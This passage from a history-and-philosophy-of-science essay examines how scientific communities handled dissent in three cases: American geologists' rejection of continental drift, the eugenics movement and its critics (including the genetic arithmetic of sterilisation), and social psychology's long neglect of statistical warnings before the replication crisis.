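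Even the lower figures are high enough that drift was clearly worth investigating. Fano and Macchia agree with Weber and Šešelja that it was rational at least to pursue the theory. The American failure then looks smaller than the usual story suggests, and also easier to establish, since Daly urged his colleagues to investigate drift and few did.

### How geologists elsewhere reacted

Geologists in other countries had the same books and journals, so their reactions are a natural comparison with the American one. Oreskes describes the European reaction as more favourable, but it varied widely. Carozzi (1985), in *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift*, found that geologists in Switzerland and the Netherlands accepted the theory quickly and enthusiastically, and that those in Spain viewed it positively. Most French, Belgian and Italian geologists were hostile.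 German opinion ranged from angry rejection, often by prominent men whose own theories were at risk, to active support.

The French and Italians rejected drift without sharing the American commitments, as far as Carozzi's account shows. The Belgians thought the Earth's surface was too symmetrical to be the remains of a broken continent. American standards were therefore not necessary for rejecting drift, although they may still explain why Americans rejected it.

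The supporters of drift tended to work in regions where it helped solve existing problems. Swiss geologists were trying to understand the Alps, where the rocks seem to have travelled a long way, and Dutch geologists were working on the complicated islands of Indonesia. Du Toit worked in South Africa, one of the places whose rocks and fossils Wegener had matched with South America's. Hayford and Bowie's best results, by contrast, came from the United States, where Pratt's model worked well. People tended to judge drift by the ground they knew, so a community whose members had mostly studied one continent was narrow even if their backgrounds varied.

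Closed criticism is harder to find in the American case. Daly held a chair at Harvard and argued for drift in print. The Carnegie Institution of Washington published du Toit's 1927 comparison of South America with South Africa. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York in 1926.

Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, gives a less flattering account. He agrees that Americans had discussed drift extensively before 1926, but thinks the symposium itself mattered much less than the volume of its purported papers published two years later. He blames the final, contemptuous rejection on a concerted effort by a few "mandarins" of the profession who would not listen to foreigners. In his view, Willis and Schuchert completed the rejection with coordinated articles, which he dates to 1932.

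If Newman is right, Americans could object freely but a few powerful men decided which objections counted, which would breach Longino's condition on equality of intellectual authority. His account is compatible with Oreskes's, because influential men still need arguments their colleagues will respect, and the three standards provided them. To judge whether these men's power mattered more than geologists' training, one would have to know whether younger geologists privately favoured drift and kept quiet. Training is the better explanation if they sincerely rejected it.

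### Solomon's test for a good consensus

The philosopher Miriam Solomon uses continental drift as a main example in *Social Empiricism* (2001). She assumes that individual scientists are always influenced by things other than evidence, such as ambition, loyalty to a teacher or familiarity with certain data. She therefore judges a community by how these influences are spread across it, rather than by whether each member is free of them. In her view, while rival theories each have some empirical success, these influences should be spread evenly between the theories so that scientists keep working on both. Consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes.

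By that test, the American consensus against drift in the 1930s was premature. Drift explained some things that fixed continents did not, and nearly all the other influences on American geologists pushed them against it. Plate tectonics is the modern theory that continents ride on large moving plates, and Solomon thinks the later consensus on it passed the test.

Oreskes (2008), in *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, objected that arguably no theory has ever met this standard, including plate tectonics. Plate tectonics had many successes in the 1960s but left some features of the continents unexplained and some questions about the Earth's interior unanswered. She also accused Solomon of ignoring a large historical literature and of praising dissent without considering how it can be misused, as in the campaigns against the evidence on tobacco and global warming.

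The objection about the standard is sound if one takes Solomon's 2001 wording literally. Wesloh, in *The Devil is in the (Historical) Details*, a set of seminar slides on the dispute, notes that Solomon had earlier required only "greater empirical success", which plate tectonics clearly had. Solomon also replied that the aim is scientific success rather than consensus, and that dissent is worth having when it explains evidence that other theories do not. Drift met that condition in 1930, unlike the tobacco companies' case.

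### How the view changed

New evidence came in the 1950s, at first from researchers studying the Earth's magnetic field rather than continental drift. Some minerals record the direction of the field when a rock forms. Two British groups, led by P. M. S. Blackett and S. K. Runcorn, measured this magnetism and found that the directions in old rocks did not point to today's magnetic poles. Either the poles had moved or the continents had. Most geophysicists favoured polar movement until the late 1950s, when comparisons with rocks from India and Australia supported continental movement.

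The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of convection currents. He proposed that the sea floor spreads apart at mid-ocean ridges and sinks back down at deep trenches. Geophysicists had meanwhile shown that the Earth's magnetic field has reversed repeatedly. Lawrence Morley in Canada, and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, realized that if both ideas were right, the sea floor on each side of a ridge should carry parallel stripes of normally and reversely magnetized rock, because each strip would keep the magnetism of the time it formed. The US Office of Naval Research had been paying for surveys of the sea floor for military purposes, so the data to test this already existed. By 1966 the data had confirmed the stripes, and by 1968 researchers had combined the results into plate tectonics.

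Pellegrini doubts that this evidence settled the matter. He divides geologists into two styles of thought, fixism and mobilism, which he thinks coexisted for centuries and determined what each side would find acceptable. He argues that a style wins when its followers take over the places where people learn. He reports a survey by Nitecki and colleagues in which 22% of American geologists had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87% had by 1977. Other studies he cites found that those who accepted it in the late 1960s were mainly young, that geologists who had published more were less likely to accept it, and that only a couple changed their position in print. Some eminent scientists never accepted drift, including Jeffreys, who was still complaining of propaganda for it in 1969.

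These findings count against the view that the whole profession changed its mind after reading the new papers. But the replacement of older members by newcomers is unlikely to account for the change on its own. If careers last forty years, a profession of constant size replaces about 40% of its members in sixteen years. Even if every newcomer believed in drift and nobody else changed sides, acceptance would have risen from 22% to only about 53%. If the profession had doubled in size, it would have had more newcomers, but acceptance would still have reached only 77%.

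The survey's finding about who had read the literature also supports Pellegrini less than he suggests. In 2019 he wrote that recent converts and firm opponents were equally unaware of the new work. In his 2022 reply to Weber and Šešelja, *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, he described both groups as equally well versed in it. Either version would suggest that reading the new work did not explain the difference between the two groups. But he also wrote in 2019 that the geologists who knew the modern evidence best had accepted drift before 1970, as one would expect if the evidence persuaded the specialists and others followed them.

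Weber and Šešelja reply that a community can be full of bias and still make its main decisions for reasons connected with the research. Pellegrini answers that they infer those reasons from the merits of the theory and do not check what geologists actually thought. In *We are All Rationalists, but it is not Enough*, Pellegrini (2023) argues more generally that what makes a theory good is a different question from why a group accepted it. He is right, but his own explanation has a similar gap. Mobilism, as he defines it, had won in biology with Darwin, a century before it won in geology, and he does not explain why universities began to fill with mobilist geologists in the 1960s. The magnetic evidence is the obvious candidate.

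The effects of new data and new members are hard to separate because the two arrived together. Physicists and oceanographers collected most of the decisive evidence, and many of them had never learned the standards that had made drift look like bad geology. Oreskes adds that by then the older commitments had weakened or disappeared. If more Americans had pursued drift in the 1930s, they might have dropped the land bridges sooner and looked harder for ways to test Holmes's currents. They would still have lacked the magnetic surveys of the sea floor, which depended on military funding that began only with the Second World War.

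## Eugenics and whether scientists agreed on it

Eugenics was a movement to improve the inherited qualities of human populations by influencing who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and over the next sixty years eugenicists helped introduce compulsory sterilisation in the United States, Germany and Scandinavia. Eugenics did more harm outside science than American geologists' dismissal of continental drift, because it prevented many people from having a family. Oreskes counts it among the failures in which scientists never really agreed. Historians have found evidence for and against this view.

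### Four claims that eugenicists combined

Eugenicists usually held several beliefs at once, although a person could hold some of them without the others:

1. Heredity is the main cause of differences in intelligence, and of poverty and crime.
2. People with bad heredity are having more children than everyone else.
3. The population would improve if these people had no children.
4. The state may force them not to have any.

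Geneticists could test the first and third claims, and a census could help with the second. No experiment could settle the fourth, and someone who accepted the other three could still find the fourth outrageous.

Charles Davenport was the leading advocate of all four in the United States. The anthropologist Jonathan Marks, in *The Eugenics Page*, calls him the most influential American geneticist of the time. In 1910, with money from the Harriman railway family, Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Its fieldworkers collected family histories, and its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, told Congress that immigrants from southern and eastern Europe were genetically inferior. Congress restricted immigration in 1924.

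Virginia legalised the forcible sterilisation of people in institutions in 1924. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), where Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". American doctors sterilised tens of thousands of people under such laws, and some programmes continued long after the Second World War.

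### How fast sterilisation could work

Most of these laws targeted "feeblemindedness", a label that doctors and officials gave to people they judged mentally deficient. From 1910 the psychologist Henry Goddard published family trees that he took as proof that feeblemindedness was a recessive trait. A person has a recessive trait only if both parents pass on the gene for it. Someone who inherits the gene from only one parent is a carrier, who seems normal but can pass it on.

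In 1908 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy and the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg independently worked out how common carriers must be. If a fraction q of the copies of a gene in a population are defective, and people choose partners without regard to it, a child has a probability q of getting a defective copy from each parent. A fraction q² of the population therefore has the trait, and a fraction 2q(1 − q) are carriers. If 1 person in 100 has the trait, q is 0.1 and 18% of people are carriers. People with the trait then hold only a tenth of the defective copies, and carriers, who seem normal, hold the rest.

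Suppose nobody with the trait has children. All parents then come from the remaining 1 − q² of the population. Carriers have one defective copy out of two, so the frequency of the defective version among parents is q(1 − q)/(1 − q²) = q/(1 + q). After n generations it is q/(1 + nq), so 1/q rises by one each generation. To cut the trait from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, 1/q has to rise from 10 to about 31.6, which takes 22 generations, or more than five centuries.

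The formula gives these numbers of affected people per 1,000:

| Generations in which no affected person has children | Starting from 10 per 1,000 | Starting from 3 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Geneticists knew this by 1917. That year Edward East of Harvard drew attention to the hidden carriers and estimated that 3 Americans in 1,000 were feebleminded. Reginald Punnett, professor of genetics at Cambridge, consulted Hardy and calculated that bringing the figure down to 1 in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years.

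### Why the arithmetic changed few minds

Some opponents of eugenics used Punnett's result as proof that sterilisation was futile. Punnett, a committed eugenicist, did not mean it that way. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) explains that he concluded eugenicists needed a better method, and suggested finding the carriers and restricting their reproduction as well. By East's estimate, about one person in ten was a carrier, so Punnett's remedy would have affected some 35 times as many people as sterilising the feebleminded.

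The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher answered Punnett in 1924. He calculated that sterilisation would reduce mental deficiency by 17.4% in one generation and by more than 40% in three. The same formula gives these figures if 1 in 100 people are affected at the start, as the table shows. Punnett had looked at how long it would take to eliminate nearly all cases, while Fisher looked at how many cases the first few generations of sterilisation would prevent.

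Fisher also objected that Punnett had assumed random mating. He thought feebleminded people sank to the lowest social class and married within it. If so, the gene would be concentrated in that class, more children would inherit it from both parents, and sterilisation would stop a larger share of the defective copies from being passed on. Hardy (1908) had himself warned that the results would be different if mating was not random.

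In *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* (2001), the historian Diane Paul reports that eugenicists understood the arithmetic by the early 1920s, but that this seems not to have led any committed eugenicist to abandon eugenics. They stopped claiming they could eliminate feeblemindedness in a generation or two, as Davenport had in 1912, but many thought even a small reduction was worth having. Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins who did much to explain the arithmetic to the public, wrote in 1931 that "every case saved is a gain".

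They were right that the arithmetic did not refute them, since it showed that sterilisation would work slowly and the third claim requires only that it work. Punnett and Fisher's assumptions were the greater weakness. Both relied on Goddard's work, in which later researchers found bias, embellishment and fabrication. Fisher doubted that a single gene was responsible for mental deficiency, but he still assumed that it was mainly inherited. His published criticism of Punnett addressed the calculations but not this shared assumption, which is the kind of blind spot that Longino's account predicts. Other scientists, however, had been questioning the assumption for years.

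### What the critics said

In *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (2011), the historian Garland Allen collected the scientific objections that critics raised at the time. One of the earliest came from inside the movement in 1913, when David Heron of Karl Pearson's eugenics laboratory in London wrote that American researchers had gathered their data with a bias towards Mendel's theory and presented it with "extraordinary carelessness". If two normal parents had a feebleminded child, the researchers assumed both were carriers and then searched the family for ancestors they could label feebleminded.

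The Eugenics Record Office's own publications support what Heron said. In 1916 one of its fieldworkers, Anna Wendt Finlayson, described a Pennsylvania man named William Dack as a silly old fellow who drank and stole sheep. Dack had been dead for almost fifty years, and she relied on what a few old neighbours remembered. The office made family trees from such reports and then looked for Mendelian patterns in them.

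Franz Boas, an anthropologist at Columbia, made the more basic objection in 1916, writing that eugenicists should have begun by finding out which traits people inherit, but had instead turned "Nature not nurture" into a dogma. Thomas Hunt Morgan, the country's leading experimental geneticist, worked in the same building as Boas. In *Human Inheritance*, a chapter of his 1925 book *Evolution and Genetics*, Morgan accepted that many physical malformations were hereditary. But he thought it extravagant to claim a single gene for feeblemindedness when nobody could say where it began and ended. He added that a family tree full of crime and drink proves little, because relatives share living conditions as well as genes. Davenport had unintentionally provided an example in 1916, when he published family trees for pellagra, a disease caused by a diet short of niacin.

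Other critics attacked the statistics behind immigration policy. Laughlin had asked prisons in 1921 for the nationality of their inmates and compared each group's share with its share of the general population. By this measure, southern and eastern Europeans seemed far more criminal than northern ones. Joseph Gilman, who taught business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out in 1924 that Laughlin had used population figures from the 1910 census, which was taken before many of these immigrants arrived. Laughlin had also ignored that most prisoners are young men, as were many recent immigrants.

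Jennings found another fault in Laughlin's figures. If northern Europeans were law-abiding, the Irish should have been too, but in Laughlin's data they were not. Jennings thought the figures separated earlier immigrants from later, poorer ones and had nothing to do with heredity. In a 1924 article, based partly on written testimony he had prepared for Congress, he argued that the same genes can produce very different people in different conditions.

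In 1927 Raymond Pearl, a colleague of Jennings at Johns Hopkins, attacked eugenics in a popular magazine, *The American Mercury*, and made national headlines. Marks is wrong to call this the first biological critique of eugenics, since Heron, Jennings and Morgan had already published theirs, though Pearl probably reached more of the public. In Britain, J. B. S. Haldane wrote the same year that much of what Americans did in the name of eugenics had about as much support from science as the Inquisition had from the gospels. In 1932 the American geneticist Hermann Muller told an international eugenics congress in New York that nobody could identify the genetically superior in a society where people grew up so unequally.

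### Critics who were still eugenicists

Many of these critics wanted a better eugenics. Heron feared that careless work would discredit a science he believed in. Pearl had supported eugenics for years before deciding it had got out of hand. Haldane objected to the Eugenics Society's class prejudice but remained open all his life to the idea that science could guide human evolution.

The Geneticists' Manifesto shows the same mixture. Muller, Haldane, the biologist Julian Huxley and about twenty others signed it in 1939. They rejected race prejudice and held that nobody could compare people's inborn worth until their living conditions were more equal. But they also wanted to improve the population's genes by voluntary means once society had changed. Paul notes that Muller and Huxley were still calling for action in the 1950s and 1960s, arguing that leaving reproduction to individuals was becoming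 dangerous.

Boas opposed eugenics itself, and so did Lionel Penrose, a British doctor who succeeded Fisher as professor of eugenics at University College London and had the word removed from the department's name. But counting every critic as an opponent of eugenics would greatly overestimate the opposition. Muller and Huxley disputed who the unfit were and what the state should do about them, but they agreed with Davenport that a society should care about the quality of its genes.

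### Was there a consensus?

Marks argues that eugenics was mainstream science. He says that in its heyday virtually every American geneticist of note sat on the advisory board of the American Eugenics Society, and that every genetics textbook of the period made the case for eugenics. The Harvard zoologist W. E. Castle (1916) titled his student textbook *Genetics and Eugenics*, and Harvard University Press printed it five times in five years. Leading journals also published work by eugenicists, including Nature, which has since acknowledged publishing several papers by Galton and others.

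This evidence shows that eugenics was respectable, but it doesn't show that scientists agreed on it. Jennings, who also sat on the advisory board, thought Laughlin's analysis was worthless. Aylward and colleagues find that early British geneticists were "far from unanimous", and Allen denies that nearly everyone in the period accepted eugenic conclusions as good science.

Whether Oreskes is right depends on the claim. Scientists did not agree that feeblemindedness was a simple inherited trait, since researchers had disputed it in print from 1913. They also disagreed about compulsory sterilisation. According to Paul, most American eugenicists in the 1910s and 1920s preferred to keep the feebleminded in institutions, and many people opposed sterilisation laws as ineffective or unfair. So when the Supreme Court approved forced sterilisation in 1927, it went further than many eugenicists would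 have.

Scientists agreed much more widely on the general idea that heredity mattered a great deal in human affairs and that society should try to improve it. American geneticists may have come close to a consensus on this before about 1925. Oreskes can point to Boas, but he was an anthropologist, and a geneticist of the time could have said that heredity was not Boas's field. Her claim is much stronger if the relevant experts include those who study how upbringing and culture affect people. They should be included, because the claim that heredity mattered a great deal is as much about the effects of environment as about those of genes. But a member of the public in 1920 would probably have asked a geneticist.

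Historians also disagree about whether science corrected the error. In *In the Name of Eugenics* (1985), Daniel Kevles distinguished "mainline" eugenicists, who tended to be conservative and prejudiced about class and race, from "reform" eugenicists, who rejected those prejudices and thought too little was known to justify coercion. He argued that advances in genetics were important in turning the reformers against the mainline. Paul objects that the advances came too early. Geneticists had the arithmetic by 1917 and already knew that several genes can affect one trait, and most of the discoverers were eugenicists themselves. She thinks revulsion at Nazi crimes and, later, the movements for civil rights and women's rights did more to discredit eugenics.

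Paul's timing argument is strong against the idea that one discovery ended eugenics but weaker against Kevles, since the reformers' best evidence came later. In 1938 Penrose published a study of 1,280 patients at an institution in Colchester, showing that mental deficiency had many causes, some genetic and some environmental. Paul concedes that she looked mainly at geneticists, and that doctors or social workers might have had different reasons for changing their minds.

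### Doubts that geneticists kept private

It was always possible to publish criticism of eugenics, but several of the people best placed to criticise it chose to do so in private. Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because he thought it was claiming more than the science could justify. He explained this only in a letter to Davenport, and his book did not appear until ten years later. Jennings told the president of the American Eugenics Society what was wrong with Laughlin's figures and then quietly left its board. Allen believes that such discretion led the public to think geneticists approved of eugenics.

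British geneticists made a similar choice collectively. In 1934 E. C. Richardson, a rabbit breeder, proposed that the Genetical Society, their professional organisation, let its committee comment publicly on questions of heredity. He was worried about Nazi statements on Jewish blood. Haldane, who was president, despised Nazi race theory but feared that "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting". The members rejected the proposal by ten votes to five. They hid a disagreement to protect their profession, much like the expert groups that Beatty describes.

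Speaking out might not have helped. Davenport and Laughlin answered published criticism defensively and hardly changed their views. A few others did respond. Goddard later withdrew his claims about the inheritance of mental ability, and the psychologist Carl Brigham withdrew his conclusion, based on army intelligence tests, that the quality of immigrants was declining. In 1923 the journalist Walter Lippmann had pointed out that scores on those tests were more closely related to years of schooling.

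### Politics, training and the people with no say

Most geneticists came from comfortable families, and they were judging the poor. Some had political reasons to question what their colleagues took for granted. Haldane, who later became a Marxist, wrote in 1924 that it was a curious policy to fight the evils of economic inequality by perpetuating it. Lancelot Hogben, another left-wing biologist, accused the Eugenics Society of snobbery and colour prejudice, and published a long attack on its science in 1931. Fisher, a conservative, attributed the same class differences to heredity.

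Aylward and colleagues say that where these men learned biology also influenced them. Haldane and Huxley studied at Oxford, where their teachers held that every visible trait is the product of both heredity and environment. Fisher learned his genetics at Cambridge from the books of Punnett and his colleague William Bateson, who gave heredity much more weight. Penrose had trained in psychiatry and medicine and knew his patients personally. Political diversity probably helped critics notice class prejudice, but it does not explain everything they noticed, and it did not turn Haldane or Muller against eugenics itself.

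Admitting women did not help much either. Many women belonged to the Eugenics Education Society, as the British society was first called. Edith Rebecca Saunders, who co-founded the Genetical Society, joined the Eugenics Society in 1927. Finlayson, who wrote the study of the Dacks, was also a woman. The dispute over Clarke's theory had been about women, and Jacobi could ask them questions that male doctors had not thought to ask. Eugenicists, however, were discussing people who were poor, disabled or foreign, and middle-class women knew little more about their lives than middle-class men did.

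A few members of the groups that eugenicists looked down on took part in the debate. Lockhart and Satya-Murti (2024), in *Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science*, name the Black psychologist Horace Mann Bond among those who called for scepticism. Redcliffe Salaman, a Jewish geneticist who worked on potatoes, seconded Richardson's proposal. But the people whom doctors classed as feebleminded had no say. They appear in the literature as symbols on a family tree. Finlayson met James Dack and described him as a good-for-nothing with a childlike mind, and nobody at the Eugenics Record Office had to answer an objection from him.

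### Why dissent did not stop the laws

Allen finds little open criticism before 1925, and most of that was in academic journals. By then Congress had restricted immigration and Virginia had passed its law. Pearl's article came out after the Supreme Court had ruled. Allen thinks the debates over these measures prompted many geneticists to speak out, so much of the criticism that might have prevented the laws came after they had passed.

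Earlier criticism might still have failed, because sterilisation spread fastest when criticism was strongest. By Paul's account, Germany, Japan and all the Scandinavian countries adopted compulsory sterilisation laws between 1933 and 1940, and governments that already had such laws enforced them more strictly. She suggests that the Depression was the reason, since keeping people in institutions was expensive and governments could send them home once they were sterilised. Critics proved that sterilisation would hardly change the next generation, but this did not address officials' wish to save money.

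Britain's Eugenics Society had more distinguished scientific support than Laughlin ever did. It printed thousands of copies of Fisher's 1924 paper to promote a bill for voluntary sterilisation, but Parliament rejected the bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89. Scientific critics deserve only limited credit for the defeat, since Hogben's book came out that same year and Penrose's main work was still to come. Legislators in Washington, meanwhile, passed a law despite objections from Boas and Jennings. In both countries, legislators' decisions seem to have depended more on politics than on how far scientists agreed.

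The critics may have had more influence on the research's funders. In 1923 the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which had taken over the funding of the Eugenics Record Office, asked Morgan, Pearl and others about the work at Cold Spring Harbor, and they said most of it was second or third rate. It sent visiting committees in the 1930s, and one called the office's index of family records futile. The institution stopped funding the office at the end of 1939, about 26 years after Heron had made much the same criticisms.

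## Social psychology and the statistical criticism it set aside

Critics of psychology's statistics, some of them eminent psychologists, published their objections from 1959 onwards, whereas many critics of eugenics had kept their doubts private or published them after the laws had passed. Hardly anyone argued that psychology's critics were wrong. Yet social psychologists, who study how other people influence what a person thinks and does, kept running and publishing experiments in much the same way for another fifty years. In the 2010s, psychologists repeated many well-known experiments and often could not get the original result. This became known as the replication crisis.

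### Missing null results and low power

In a typical experiment, a psychologist treats two groups of people differently and measures the difference between them. She then calculates how often chance would produce a difference at least that large if the treatment had no effect. If this would happen less than 5% of the time, the result is called statistically significant, and she will usually report it as support for her idea. Otherwise, it is called a null result.

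In 1959 Theodore Sterling reported that of 294 articles using significance tests in four psychology journals, only eight reported a null result. If twenty researchers test a false idea, on average one of them will get a significant result by chance, and if no one else publishes, readers see only support for the idea. Walster (1970) repeated Sterling's figures and told a joke about a prisoner who spends months planning an escape before an older prisoner mentions that he tried it himself twenty years ago. The older man explains that he kept quiet because nobody publishes negative results.

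Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University, made the second criticism in 1962. It concerned power, the probability that a study will give a significant result if the effect being tested is real and of a given size. Power rises with the number of participants. Cohen calculated it for the studies in the 1960 volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. He defined a medium effect as a difference of half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals vary). The studies' average power to detect an effect of that size was 0.48, slightly less than an even chance.

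Anyone who read both papers could have seen that something was wrong. If studies miss about half the real effects, and some of the ideas they test are false, fewer than half the studies should give significant results. In Sterling's journals, 97% of the articles reported them. The comparison is rough, because an article may report several tests and some effects are larger than medium. But the gap is so wide that researchers must have been leaving out null results, trying different analyses until one came out significant, or both.

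### How many positive results are true

Low power hides real effects and makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and their studies have a power of 35%. They will get positive results for 35 of the true ideas. With a false-positive rate of 5%, they will also get positive results for 45 of the 900 false ones. Only 35 of the 80 positive results, or 44%, are true.

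The 5% rate holds only if the researcher decides in advance how to analyse her data. If she tries several analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result, more of the false ideas will pass. The second column below shows the results if 30% of them do.

| | Analysis fixed in advance | Flexible analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results from 100 true ideas | 35 | 35 |
| Positive results from 900 false ideas | 45 | 270 |
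| Share of positive results that are true | 44% | 11% |

This slightly understates the accuracy of flexible analysis, which would also detect more of the true effects. But even if it detected all 100, only 27% of the positive results would be true.

Low power also makes the true effects look bigger than they are. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant. If the real difference is 0.5, every significant estimate is too high, and anyone who repeats the study should expect a smaller effect.

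### Meehl's objection to the tests themselves

In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), Paul Meehl argued that the usual significance test was too easy to pass, even when researchers did everything properly. He thought two groups of people are almost never exactly alike on anything. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and 91% of the possible pairs of variables were significantly related. With a large enough sample, nearly every comparison will show a difference, so a theory only has to predict the direction of the difference. A worthless theory will get that right half the time. Meehl compared it to a theory of the weather that correctly predicts rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

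If a true theory always predicts the right direction and a worthless one does so half the time, a correct prediction only doubles the odds that the theory is true. A theory with a 10% chance of being true would rise to about 18%. Theories in physics usually predict a particular number, so more precise measurement makes the test harder to pass, whereas in psychology it made the test easier. Cohen's remedy of larger samples would therefore not have satisfied Meehl, who wanted theories that predicted more than a direction. Meehl admitted that his argument was less convincing for experiments that assign people to groups at random, which social psychologists often run, but he thought it still applied.

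Meehl also complained that his profession rewarded "cuteness" in experimental design. A clever experiment usually depends on several doubtful assumptions, so when the prediction fails, the researcher can blame one of them and test that assumption in the next experiment. Meehl thought someone could become a full professor this way without ever risking the refutation of a theory.

Even admirers of the paper may have missed its main point. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the writer admits to missing it on an earlier reading, although Meehl had italicized it in his first paragraph.

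### Agreement without change

Meehl wrote that he would be surprised if any psychologist or statistician disagreed with him. Psychologists did cite the critics. Citations of Cohen's textbook on statistical power, for example, rose from 4 in 1971 to 214 in 1987.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1989), in *Do Studies of Statistical Power Have an Effect on the Power of Studies?*, checked whether this criticism had made a difference. They returned to the journal Cohen had surveyed and found that median power for a medium effect had fallen from 0.46 in 1960 to 0.37 in 1984. It fell because researchers had begun using stricter thresholds when they ran several tests, a sensible precaution that requires larger samples to maintain power. Only 2 of 64 experiments mentioned power, and none estimated it. When researchers hoped for a null result, they generally took one as confirmation, although median power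 in those cases was only 0.25.

By 1984 social psychology had moved from that journal to the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. But Rossi's *Statistical Power of Psychological Research* (1990) included the newer journal in a survey of 6,155 tests from 1982 and found a power of 0.57 for medium effects, only a little better than Cohen's figure. The small experiments on groupthink date from the same period. Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) noted that a dozen other surveys had found no material improvement either, except in fields that use large samples, such as sociology and market research. Szucs and Ioannidis's *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* (2017) found a median power of 0.44 across 3,801 recent papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Null results also stayed rare, and Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam (1995) concluded that the practices behind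 publication bias had not changed in thirty years.

Most psychologists kept using small samples without defending them, so their field failed Longino's uptake condition even on the generous reading. The American geologists had at least answered their critics by appealing to land bridges.

### Why researchers and journals ignored the critics

An individual psychologist had good reasons to ignore Cohen. Suppose she can recruit 200 people to study a real effect of medium size. One study with all 200 has a 94% chance of a significant result. If she instead runs five studies with 40 people each, each has a power of only 34%, but she has an 87% chance of at least one significant result and will get 1.7 on average. If the effect does not exist, the single study has a 5% chance of a publishable result and the five small ones have a 23% chance of at least one. Marjan Bakker, Annette van Dijk and Jelte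 Wicherts made this argument in 2012. A careful researcher who ran one large study at a time would therefore have published less than rivals who ran several small ones.

Editors could have changed the incentives, but they preferred positive results. In a 1986 study of research submitted to counselling psychology journals, Coursol and Wagner found that journals had accepted 80% of the papers with significant results and only half of those without. Walster's paper had already proposed in 1970 that editors decide whether to publish a study before seeing its results, but psychology journals took more than forty years to try this on any scale.

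Reviewers made things worse by asking for tidier papers. In 2011 Diederik Stapel, a prominent social psychologist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, admitted inventing data. The joint 2012 report of the three committees that investigated him, often called the Levelt report, also criticised the journals. Reviewers had sometimes asked authors to leave out conditions in which the expected effect had not appeared, and had favoured an elegant story over a complete one. The committees examined only the work of Stapel and his co-authors, so they could not say how common this was, but honest researchers submitted to the same journals and would have faced the same reviewers.

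Journals were also reluctant to publish replications. In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published nine experiments in which Daryl Bem, a well-known social psychologist at Cornell, claimed to have found evidence that people can sense the future. In one of them, students did better in a recall test on words that they practised only afterwards. Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French repeated that experiment three times and found no such effect. The journal rejected their paper without sending it to reviewers, on the grounds that it did not publish replications. The paper eventually appeared in *PLoS ONE*, an online journal that did not require papers to be novel. Bem's journal did publish a much larger set of failed replications by another group in 2012.

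### What finally got psychologists' attention

Bem had used his field's standard methods, so readers who thought his conclusion absurd had to ask what other false conclusions those methods could appear to support.

Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn answered that question later in 2011, in *False-Positive Psychology*. They simulated experiments in which there was no effect and the researcher could make four common choices: measuring two outcomes and reporting the better one, adding participants if the first batch did not give a significant result, adjusting for gender, and dropping one of three conditions. Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8–13%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

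They then produced a false positive with real people. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to a piece of music that comes with Windows. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they reported that those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, a statistically significant difference. They had assigned the students at random, and a song cannot change anyone's date of birth. Later they disclosed what they had left out, including a third song, several other measurements and their repeated checks of the results as the data came in.

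Sterling and Meehl had described these problems in general terms. Simmons and his colleagues listed practices that most of their readers had used themselves, and showed that these practices could produce an absurd finding.

### The first large replications

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers organised by the social psychologist Brian Nosek, published the best-known test in 2015. They repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008, using the original materials where they could and consulting the original authors. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the average effect was about half as large. The New York Times (2026) gives 39% for the same project, which is the share of replications that the replicators judged successful. About a quarter of the social psychology findings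 replicated, compared with half in cognitive psychology.

Results varied widely with the choice of studies. In 2014 the Many Labs project ran the same set of experiments with 36 groups of participants and confirmed 10 of 13 effects. *Psychology, replication & beyond* recounts that, the same year, researchers writing for a special issue of the journal *Social Psychology* failed to confirm the original results in 10 of 13 studies. The issue's editors had asked for important findings whose truth was uncertain, so the low rate is unsurprising. Neither figure is strong evidence about the field as a whole, and even the 2015 project covered only one year of three journals.

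### Complaints about tone and unfair replications

Some psychologists thought the critics were treating people badly. In 2016 a draft column by Susan Fiske, a social psychologist at Princeton and a past president of the Association for Psychological Science, circulated online. In it, she accused unnamed critics of "methodological terrorism", a phrase she removed before publication. She complained that people were making accusations on blogs and social media, where no editor checked them, and attacking researchers as well as research. She said some of her colleagues had left the field because of it.

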